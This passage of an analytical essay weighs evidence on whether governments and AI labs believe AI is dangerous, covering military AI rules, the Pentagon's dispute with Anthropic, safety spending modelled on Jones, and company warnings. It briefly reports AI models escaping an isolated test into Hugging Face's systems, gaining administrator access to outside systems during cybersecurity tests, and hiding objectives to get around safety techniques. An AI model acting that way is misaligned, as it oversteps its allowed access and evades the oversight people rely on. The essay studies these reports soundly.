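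Soldiers often have to make this kind of comparison. An airline can cancel a flight if it doubts an engine, but an army that waits for better equipment may lose people, or a war. The law of war also allows attacks that commanders expect to kill some civilians, as long as the harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage. The people who benefit from a risky weapon are also often not the people it endangers.

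So an army's use of AI is poor evidence that its officers think AI is safe. But officers who accept the loss of a bomber, or even of a town, might not accept a serious risk to everyone on Earth. If armed forces began to use a system that many experts thought could escape human control, their decision would be much harder to explain as ordinary military risk-taking.

### Rules that cost speed

Rules that slow military use of AI may be better evidence of whether governments fear it than adoption is. Several such rules exist, but each has a more ordinary explanation than fear of losing control.

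The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense adopted in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the revised version, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, which takes time, but the directive doesn't ban any weapon or require a person to approve every shot. Its stated aim is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, including failures caused by software errors and enemy jamming, which suggests a concern about unreliability. Legal duty also seems to matter, because the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent case but not the legal review. The department's AI principles also call for a way to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.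 That comes closer to a fear of losing control, but an off switch is also an ordinary engineering precaution for an armed machine. In January Hegseth told officials to bring existing AI policies into line with his strategy, so the Pentagon may now be less willing to accept delay.

The clearest rule covers nuclear weapons. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end their use. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The main worry is accidental escalation, in which an error leads to a war that neither side wanted. This worry predates modern AI. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that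 the alarm was false. Keeping a human in charge also has little downside, since submarines at sea could retaliate even if a president took time to decide. Governments with no fear of advanced AI would probably make the same promise.

Trump and Xi may have extended the idea to other military decisions when they met in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this. An unwritten promise is easy to make or break, and neither side could easily check the other's compliance. The word "involved" could also cover an officer who approves a target every 86 seconds. If the understanding is real, it probably reflects concern about accidental escalation,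 because each country is safer when the other keeps people in charge. China's account of the talks used the broader phrase "always under human control", which could also reflect a fear of losing control but doesn't commit anyone to a particular limit.

Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks mostly reflect concern about legal duties, especially the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and doubts about whether machines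 can do so reliably. Delegates would disagree in much the same way if every weapon did exactly what its designers intended. American and Russian resistance isn't good evidence that those governments are unafraid, since either might doubt that its rivals would comply. Compliance would be harder to check than it is for missiles, which can be counted, because an inspector can't easily tell from looking at a drone whether its software waits for a human's approval.

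### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, although it expected the refusal to be expensive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited those two uses but allowed it to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

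Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which would let him treat Anthropic as essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

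Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed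 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

The designation reflects the Pentagon's fear of the supplier rather than of AI itself. In a memo justifying it, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. However, Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

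Judge Lin also compared the government's words with its actions and doubted that the fear was sincere. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a threat. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. An official who expected sabotage would be unlikely to do any of this.

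Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, offers a better defense of the Pentagon. He argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses of its product (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). That concern is reasonable, but an army could have it about a supplier of trucks. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges raised a concern about AI itself. One called the model "still unpredictable" and the other called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These remarks apply equally to every other company's models, so if unpredictability had been the Pentagon's real objection, it would have stopped using those models too. Instead it promised its forces "a diverse suite of AI capabilities" from several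 suppliers.

### What Anthropic's refusal cost, and what it shows

The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, a little over 1% of the company's annualized revenue in late 2025. Anthropic told the court that the penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. The company was seeking the court's protection, so it had a reason to give a high estimate. But Hegseth had threatened the penalties before Anthropic refused, so Amodei knew he was risking much more than the contract.

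Anthropic seems to have lost much less from the refusal than it feared. Roytburg reports that by June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Yet the company's revenue kept growing quickly, and investors were eager to buy its shares in November. It helped that the court in California had suspended some of the penalties in March. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. The loss Anthropic expected in February is better evidence of what it believed than the loss it suffered. It may also have expected some benefit, since a reputation for keeping to its principles could attract customers and staff.

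The refusal therefore looks like a costly signal, but mainly of ethical conviction and doubts about reliability. Amodei told the department that lethal autonomous warfare was beyond what Claude could do reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. Better technology might remove that fear of accidents. He also objected to surveillance, because AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law did not anticipate. That problem gets worse as AI improves. In a January essay, he had warned that such abuses could lead to "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Someone who counts that as a catastrophe can reasonably treat the refusal as evidence that Anthropic fears catastrophic misuse by governments.

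A company with no fear of catastrophe could have refused for similar reasons. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer moved to stop American prisons from using its products in executions, which did not imply that it thought its drugs threatened humanity. Refusing to take part in something is often a moral decision about one's own role. Anthropic even offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, which would have kept Anthropic's models out of autonomous weapons but would not have stopped the Pentagon from using other AI in them.

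A lab whose main fear was losing control of its models might have fought over different terms. Anthropic allowed the department to use Claude in offensive cyber operations, although hacking is one of the skills that would most help an AI system escape control. It also accepted that it could not see the department's prompts or shut down a model after delivery. If Claude began to act against its users' intentions on a military network, Anthropic would have to rely on the department to notice. Anthropic may have had little choice, since armed forces rarely let suppliers watch their secret work.

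## What spending on safety implies about believed risk

Spending on safety looks like better evidence of fear than spending on data centers or drones, because it buys lower risk instead of more capability. Lower risk is worth little to P, who expects no catastrophe, but a good deal to PD.

A lab's safety spending indicates how much risk its leaders see only if we know how much someone who believed in a given risk would spend. The economist Charles Jones works this out for a whole society in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025).

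### How much a frightened society would spend

In Jones's model, people divide their income between ordinary consumption and making AI safer. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and spending during those years makes extinction less likely. People should keep adding to the safety budget until another dollar there is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. The best budget then satisfies

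*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, so the left side is safety spending divided by the rest of income. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what people's remaining years are worth to them, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption.

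Jones first tries deliberately low numbers. He sets the risk at 1% and effectiveness at 0.01, so spending 1% more would cut the risk only from 1% to 0.9999%. The right side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. Even on these assumptions, it could be worth spending about 1.8% of GDP on safety, which for the United States is more than $500 billion a year.

In the full model, effectiveness changes as spending rises. The baseline again puts the risk at 1%, and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people give modest weight to future generations. A 1% risk is low compared with the estimates in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, where the median was 5% or 10%, depending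 on the question.

Jones compares these figures with the response to Covid-19. The disease posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and the United States gave up about 4% of GDP. If a 0.3% risk was worth that much, a 1% risk from AI could easily be worth more. But people who stayed home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves and those around them, while people who pay for AI safety research protect everyone on Earth a little. So people may fear AI as much as they feared Covid and still be less willing to pay.

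Even during the pandemic, people gave up much less than a model of this kind would have supported. Jones and two colleagues had earlier estimated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%. No lockdown could have prevented every death, so the United States shouldn't have spent the full 28%. Still, Americans were plainly afraid of Covid, so an actor can be afraid of a risk and spend far less on it than a model recommends.

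### Working back from a budget to a belief

Jones calculates a budget from a risk, but someone observing a real government has to infer the risk from the budget. The formula above doesn't allow that when the budget is zero. A 1% increase in a budget of zero adds no spending, so effectiveness is zero and the formula's two sides are equal at any level of risk.

Jones's more detailed assumptions get around this. Suppose that *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and *φ* is the fraction of it that money could ever remove. Each year's worth of GDP removes a share *ξ* of whatever removable risk is left. If people spend a share *s* of their income for *T* years, the remaining risk is

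*δ* = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀e^(−*as*), where *a* = −*T* ln(1 − *ξ*).

The first dollar does the most good, so if that dollar isn't worth spending, none is. A life is worth about 120 years of consumption here instead of 180, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and they discount the future slightly. Spending nothing is therefore best when

*δ*₀ < 1/(120 · *φ* · *a*).

Jones gives a rougher version of this condition but does not use it to infer anyone's beliefs. The numbers here are new calculations from his assumptions. With *φ* at 0.5, *T* at 10 and *ξ* at 0.5, *a* is 6.93 and the threshold is about 0.24%, so a society that shared those views about effectiveness and spent almost nothing would have to think the risk was below that. If it thought spending a year's GDP would remove only 5% of the removable risk, *a* would be 0.51 and spending nothing would fit any risk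 up to about 3.2%.

For a positive budget, the same assumptions give an exact risk, *δ*₀ = e^(*as*)/(120*φa*(1 − *s*)²). The formula includes (1 − *s*)² because people value each remaining dollar more as they spend more of their income on safety. The table keeps *φ* at 0.5 and *T* at 10.

| Removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Belief implied by spending nothing | By spending 1% of GDP | By spending 5% of GDP |
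|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.24% | 0.26% | 0.38% |
| 20% | Below 0.75% | 0.78% | 0.93% |
| 5% | Below 3.2% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 1% | Below 17% | 17% | 18% |

One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. In the top row, increasing spending from zero to that amount raises the implied risk only from 0.24% to 0.26%. Moving down the first column, from optimism to pessimism about what money can do, multiplies it by about 70. An observer can therefore infer very little about believed risk from the size of a budget without also knowing how much good the spender thinks money would do. A government that spends almost nothing may think the risk is small, or it may doubt that spending would help.

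Low spending on safety could plausibly reflect doubt that money would reduce the risk much. When Jones ran his model with ten million random combinations of assumptions, the best safety budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the combinations, mostly those in which the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

Other people expect money to help a great deal. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its chips between customers, capability research and safety research. In one scenario, a lab going at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Moving more of the customers' compute into safety research, especially early on, cuts that to 51%. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research progresses, which nobody has measured. But a lab leader who accepted these results and still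 spent little on safety could not justify it by saying that more money wouldn't help.

Gan's model also weakens the excuse that it is too early to spend much because the dangerous systems are still to come. Safety knowledge lowers every later risk, so early research reduces risk for longer, and it costs less in lost sales while AI systems are still weak. The excuse is stronger if safety research is about to become much more productive, because a dollar spent next year might then achieve more than a dollar spent now.

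An actor that spends little on AI safety may have little fear of AI, or it may have little hope that safety research will help. An observer may be able to tell which by looking at what else the actor does. An actor that is afraid but has given up on safety research should be more interested in slowing AI down than one that isn't afraid.

### When others bear most of the harm

In Jones's model, the people who pay for safety also receive all of its benefits. A lab pays the full cost of its safety research, but most of the people it might save are outside the lab. Suppose a lab has the same options as the society in the top row but counts only 1% of the harm its spending could prevent. Each dollar then seems to the lab to do a hundredth as much good, so the threshold rises from 0.24% to 24%. The lab's leaders could believe there is a 20% chance of extinction and still see no reason to spend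 anything.

The 1% figure is hypothetical, and lab leaders presumably care about their own and their families' lives. But the effect is real, and Jones concludes that without intervention the result is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

Governments have a milder form of the same problem. A country with a tenth of a larger country's population and income can buy only a tenth as much research with the same share of its income, although all of its people are at risk. So in the model, its threshold is 2.4% instead of 0.24%. It would do better to let the larger country pay, but the larger country may also be hoping for help.

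A small safety budget is weak evidence that an actor doesn't fear AI, especially if the actor is a company. A large budget is stronger evidence that the actor does fear AI if the spending brings no other benefit, because the actor is paying despite strong reasons to leave the work to others.

### What labs and governments spend

The best recent figure for a lab comes from Anthropic, which published an analysis of its compute use on September 17, 2026, days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that safety research took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20. Counting only research done by AI itself, the share was about 12%.

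Anthropic calls the 6% estimate conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what models answer). But the figure comes from a single week, and Anthropic calculated it itself. The company plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), it considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify. A company that warns of catastrophe might have preferred to report a higher figure, which is some reason to trust this one.

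Safety research also tends to need less compute than training a frontier model, as Anthropic points out, so its share of compute understates its share of effort. If a quarter of a lab's researchers worked on safety and each used a fifth as much compute as a capability researcher, safety would take only about 6% of the research compute.

The 6% looks close to some of Jones's results, but it is a share of Anthropic's research compute, while Jones's results are shares of GDP. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. If all of that had gone to research, 6% would be about $600 million for safety research, or $2.4 billion a year, which is less than 0.01% of American GDP. The true figure for compute is lower because some of it serves customers, but salaries would add to the total.

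No other lab has published a comparable share. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and people familiar with the team told reporters that it never received the promised compute. The pledge was also for a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's compute would have shrunk as the company grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples every year. If its compute grew as fast, a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 would have been less than 1% of what it had three years later.

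In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest internal work, which adds about 20% to the compute needed for whatever it covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for this. OpenAI changed its approach after its models broke out of an isolated test in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The monitoring is fairly good evidence that OpenAI fears its own systems will do things nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI fears a catastrophe, since a company worried only about lawsuits would also want to keep its models from breaking into another firm.

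Governments have given their AI institutes much less. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Budgets have changed since then, but 1% of one year's GDP would be about 270 times the British sum and nearly 30,000 times the American sum.

| | Amount | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
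| Jones's baseline for AI safety | 15.8% | GDP |
| American losses during Covid-19 | About 4% | GDP |
| Jones's rough low estimate for AI safety | 1.8% | GDP |
| Anthropic's safety research, July 2026 | About 6% | Its own AI research compute |
| The same research, at most | 0.008% | American GDP |
| British institute's initial funding, 2023 | 0.004% | British GDP |
| American institute's funding, 2024 | 0.00003% | American GDP |

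Besides the institutes, governments fund university research on AI safety and pay regulators, but total spending is probably still far below anything in Jones's baseline. A planner who accepted his baseline and put the risk at 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, would spend about 39% of GDP. Amodei's estimate includes catastrophes that leave survivors, which would justify spending somewhat less, but no plausible adjustment would reduce 39% to 0.00003%.

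The American figure makes it unlikely that the people who control the federal budget both fear an AI catastrophe and think that government research could do much to prevent one. It doesn't show that the government believes the risk is below 0.24%, because the model assumes a single decision-maker who has thought about the danger and chosen the best budget, and Congress doesn't set budgets that way. Many members have probably never formed a view of the probability of extinction, and those who have may doubt that an institute would reduce it.

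### Safety work that pays for itself

One objection to all these figures is that much of what labs call safety work also improves their products. A company that didn't think AI was dangerous would pay for that work too, so spending on it is not evidence that a lab thinks AI is dangerous.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method for training AI on human judgments. People compared pairs of attempts at a task, and the system learned to produce more of what they preferred. Several of the researchers worked on safety and wanted AI to pursue goals that are hard to write down. The method later helped turn language models that only continued text into chatbots that follow instructions, and it became essential to ChatGPT. Any company that wanted to sell a chatbot would have paid for it.

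A lab that believed AI was powerful but not dangerous would still fund most work on reliability, because customers will pay more for a model that doesn't invent legal cases or delete their files. This work can also reduce the chance of a disaster, but an observer can't tell whether the lab did it for that reason.

A lab with no fear of catastrophe would also pay for much of the work that guards against misuse. A company that helps a criminal attack a hospital may lose customers and face lawsuits. The reported jailbreak of Fable 5 led to an order that took Anthropic's two newest models off the market for 18 days, which gives even a lab without that fear a financial reason to invest in safeguards. Spending on misuse is better evidence that a lab fears catastrophe when it goes beyond what customers, courts and regulators demand. For example, a lab might block legitimate biology questions and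 lose paying scientists to make a biological attack slightly less likely.

Research on future systems is the hardest safety spending to explain if a lab isn't afraid of AI. It includes methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, and studies of whether a model could hide its aims from the people testing it. Little of this helps sell the current product. P also expects to sell very capable systems and wants them to obey, but thinks obedience will come easily and so sees little need for the research. An unafraid lab might still fund some of it to attract talented researchers who care about safety, or to reassure regulators.

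Two proposals from November 2026 suggest ways to separate this work from the rest. Both are meant for an agreement to slow AI down, under which a lab could cheat by relabeling capability research as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any compute that improves capabilities as capability compute, even if it also improves safety. Labs would publish their totals and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that they had not counted as capability work, and an outside auditor would check them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather label harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds AI up.

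The strict rule also suits the study of beliefs because it excludes much of the safety work that a lab with no fear of AI would do for its own benefit. Suppose one lab reports spending 20% of its research compute on safety, but an unafraid lab would have spent 18% on the same projects. A second lab reports 6%, where an unafraid lab would have spent 1%. The second lab has given up more of its compute for safety, 5 percentage points compared with 2, so its spending is better evidence of fear. But a strict count can make a fearful lab appear to do little safety work if its best safety ideas also improve its models.

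What the lab gives up for safety also matters. In Gan's model, taking compute from customers reduces the lab's sales but leaves its research on schedule, while taking it from capability research delays the lab's next AI model. P would probably mind the delay more. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and notes that demand has historically exceeded supply. So Anthropic could have used its safety chips to earn revenue or speed up its next AI model, but its figures don't show which it gave up.

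Anthropic's 6% excludes work that improves capability as well as safety, which makes it better evidence than a larger figure that included such work. P might spend 1% or 2% on safety-only research to help with recruitment and reputation, but 6% of a scarce resource is harder to explain that way. The figure seems to be moderate evidence that the people who set Anthropic's research budget believe AI is dangerous, but it is little help in judging whether they put the risk at 1% or 25%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated to slow down, so the 6% may partly reflect how much it thinks it can spare while its rivals aren't slowing down.

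## Whether companies' warnings show belief in danger

Several lab leaders say outright that AI could kill everyone. But as Serazio points out, such warnings also advertise AI's power, so a company that doesn't fear AI might issue them too.

### The argument that the warnings are hype

When scientists linked smoking to disease, cigarette companies asked for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, traces this tactic to a meeting of executives at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions. He argues that AI executives use a new tactic of talking about future catastrophes to distract people from the harm their products do now.

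Kayser-Bril's main example comes from 2023, when European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. In March, some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter about the risk of extinction. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the letter's words and praising voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the Act.

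Together with Serazio's point, this gives an argument in five steps:

1. A company that says its AI could end humanity implies that its AI is extremely powerful.
2. Investors and customers will pay more for powerful AI.
3. Talk of future catastrophe also distracts lawmakers from present harms, and suggests that only the people who built the technology can control it.
4. So a company with no fear of AI would gain by warning about it.
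5. So such warnings are no evidence that a company is afraid.

Even if the first four steps are right, the fifth doesn't follow. Suppose half of all unafraid lab leaders would warn of extinction for the publicity, and 80% of frightened ones would give the same warning. A frightened leader is then 1.6 times as likely to warn as an unafraid one, so an observer who began with even odds should put the chance that a leader who warns is frightened at 62%. The warnings would be worthless as evidence only if unafraid leaders were just as likely to give them as frightened ones.

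Two facts also complicate Kayser-Bril's history. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic never signed the March letter, so they broke no promise by continuing their work. The final AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so if the labs hoped that talk of catastrophe would spare them regulation, it partly backfired.

He also points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of a catastrophe at its reactors. It presumably did so because danger puts off customers and regulators. A company that plays up danger is doing something most industries consider bad for business, so it may have found a way to benefit from the warnings, or it may believe them.

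### Replies to the hype argument

Some of the warnings are older than the companies. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay from late 2024, collects what technology executives have said about extinction. In February 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He didn't help found OpenAI until nearly a year later, so he had no AI product to advertise at the time. The idea goes back much further, to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

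This is good evidence that Altman was worried in 2015, but much weaker evidence about what he believes now. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct.

Companies whose leaders dismiss the danger also make a lot of money. When Obsolete's essay appeared, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only current leader of a big technology firm who had explicitly said that AI threatened human existence. Nvidia's value had grown about eightfold in two years under Jensen Huang, who compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. If warnings were such good advertising, more executives would probably give them, whatever they believed.

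At least one executive seems to have thought warnings were bad for business. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world.

This reply works less well for young companies. Nvidia can point to its profits, but a startup trying to raise billions of dollars before it makes a profit needs a more dramatic story. Whether a company benefits from warnings also depends on its business model. Meta published the weights of its leading models for years, so it stood to lose if regulators decided that releasing the weights of powerful models was dangerous. A lab that keeps its weights secret might gain from the same decision.

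Another test is whether companies warn more when they are raising money, as they should if warnings attract investors. Obsolete's essay finds the opposite. Altman talked about extinction less as OpenAI got closer to profitability, and Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits in October 2024 as Anthropic grew. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Amodei softening his predictions about job losses in May 2026, as a share sale approached.

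But Amodei hasn't always been quiet before raising money. In January 2026, he warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world was closer to real danger than in 2023, though he also told readers to avoid "doomerism". In September, weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, he called for the industry to slow down. The timing therefore counts somewhat against the hype argument in Altman's case and is mixed in Amodei's. Either man may also have changed his tone because he changed his mind.

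Some warnings come with a request for regulation, which most companies try to avoid. In his January essay, Amodei asked for laws requiring every frontier lab to disclose its safety practices (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Critics suspect he wants rules that would hurt his competitors. Huang and others have reportedly accused him of thinking that only he can build AI safely and therefore wanting to control the whole industry (Fortune, 2025). Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard".

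How much a company's request for regulation reveals about its beliefs depends on the rule. A disclosure law demands little of a company that already publishes most of what the law would require. Rules that could stop a company from releasing a model are a better test. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. A company that believed AI was dangerous might still oppose a badly written bill, but OpenAI's opposition is what we would expect if the hype argument were right. Anthropic asked for changes and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he vetoed it.

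### What makes a warning expensive

Talk in interviews costs very little. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues that it even helped Anthropic to stand out as the cautious lab. A warning can become expensive in three main ways:

- The speaker may face lawsuits if the statement is false or misleading.
- The speaker may lose a job, shares or customers.
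- The warning may frighten off buyers just before a share sale.

The last of these costs could be large. In September 2026 bankers were discussing a valuation of up to $2 trillion for Anthropic. At $2 trillion, a warning that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders $20 billion.

Even an expensive warning is poor evidence of fear if staying silent would have cost as much. A warning is also weaker evidence when the person giving it bears little of the loss. An employee whose post lowers the company's value by $20 billion bears only a tiny part of that.

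### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a registration statement (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The statement includes a prospectus for investors, with a long section of "risk factors". Anthropic made its filing public on October 26, 2026.

Nolan reports that Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern. Autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. If they are misaligned, they could undermine that work or start "operating outside of our intended controls". They have also become better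 at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

These warnings describe loss of control clearly, and at first sight, making them seems risky for the company. Anthropic's officers and directors are legally responsible for the filing's contents, and they were asking investors for money. State of AI argued beforehand that, for this reason, warnings that had carried no consequences for companies would now carry some.

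But under US securities law, companies also take a legal risk if they leave a danger out. Investors can sue over a prospectus that misleads them by omitting an important fact, and they have a harder time suing over a danger it clearly described. Meredith Ervine (2026), who writes for a securities-law blog, explains that risk factors exist partly "to protect the company against lawsuits". In February she wondered whether AI companies would list the end of humanity, and joked that nobody would be left to sue. But she also thought it would look strange to omit a danger that their chief executives had discussed in public.

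Suppose Amodei had never been afraid and had spent years warning about extinction for publicity. His lawyers would still have wanted the danger in the prospectus, because otherwise an investor could ask why the company had left out what its chief executive told journalists. Once he had given those interviews, the prospectus would almost certainly have included the warning under either P or PD, so the warning's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

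Anthropic had some choice about the wording. Ervine searched earlier companies' filings and found vague sentences about AI's "broad effects on society", which the companies connected to lawsuits and damage to their reputations. State of AI expected Anthropic to describe its fears in the same terms. Anthropic discussed liability and reputation, but it also named existential risk directly, which is slightly more than a company without such fears needed to say.

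The length of the section is weak evidence that a company believes its technology is dangerous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares Anthropic's 69,800 words with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, and nobody takes that as a sign that it expects its computers to cause deaths.

The specific admissions are stronger evidence about the danger itself than about Anthropic's beliefs, because US courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models got into other organizations' real computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic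 also said it found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports another admission, that the returns on Anthropic's safety spending are unclear. This fits a little better with Anthropic believing that AI is dangerous as well as powerful, since a company that believed only that AI is powerful would mostly fund safety work that pays for itself. But a careful lawyer would want the filing to include this admission whichever the company believed.

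### A disaster too big to insure

Anthropic also warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that, according to the filing, insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money. Insurers base their prices on past losses, and they have no past AI catastrophes to study.

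The company may expect something terrible without expecting human extinction, because a loss far short of extinction can still be too big for insurers. Natural disasters cost insurers worldwide roughly $140 billion in 2024. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and factories in several countries could cost more while leaving nearly everyone alive. Extinction would not lead to insurance claims, because nobody would be left to make them.

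Anthropic also had ordinary reasons for the warning. It told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance had already failed to pay all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). A company that had just lost money that way would probably mention the limits of its insurance even if it thought AI was harmless.

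### Did Anthropic play the danger down?

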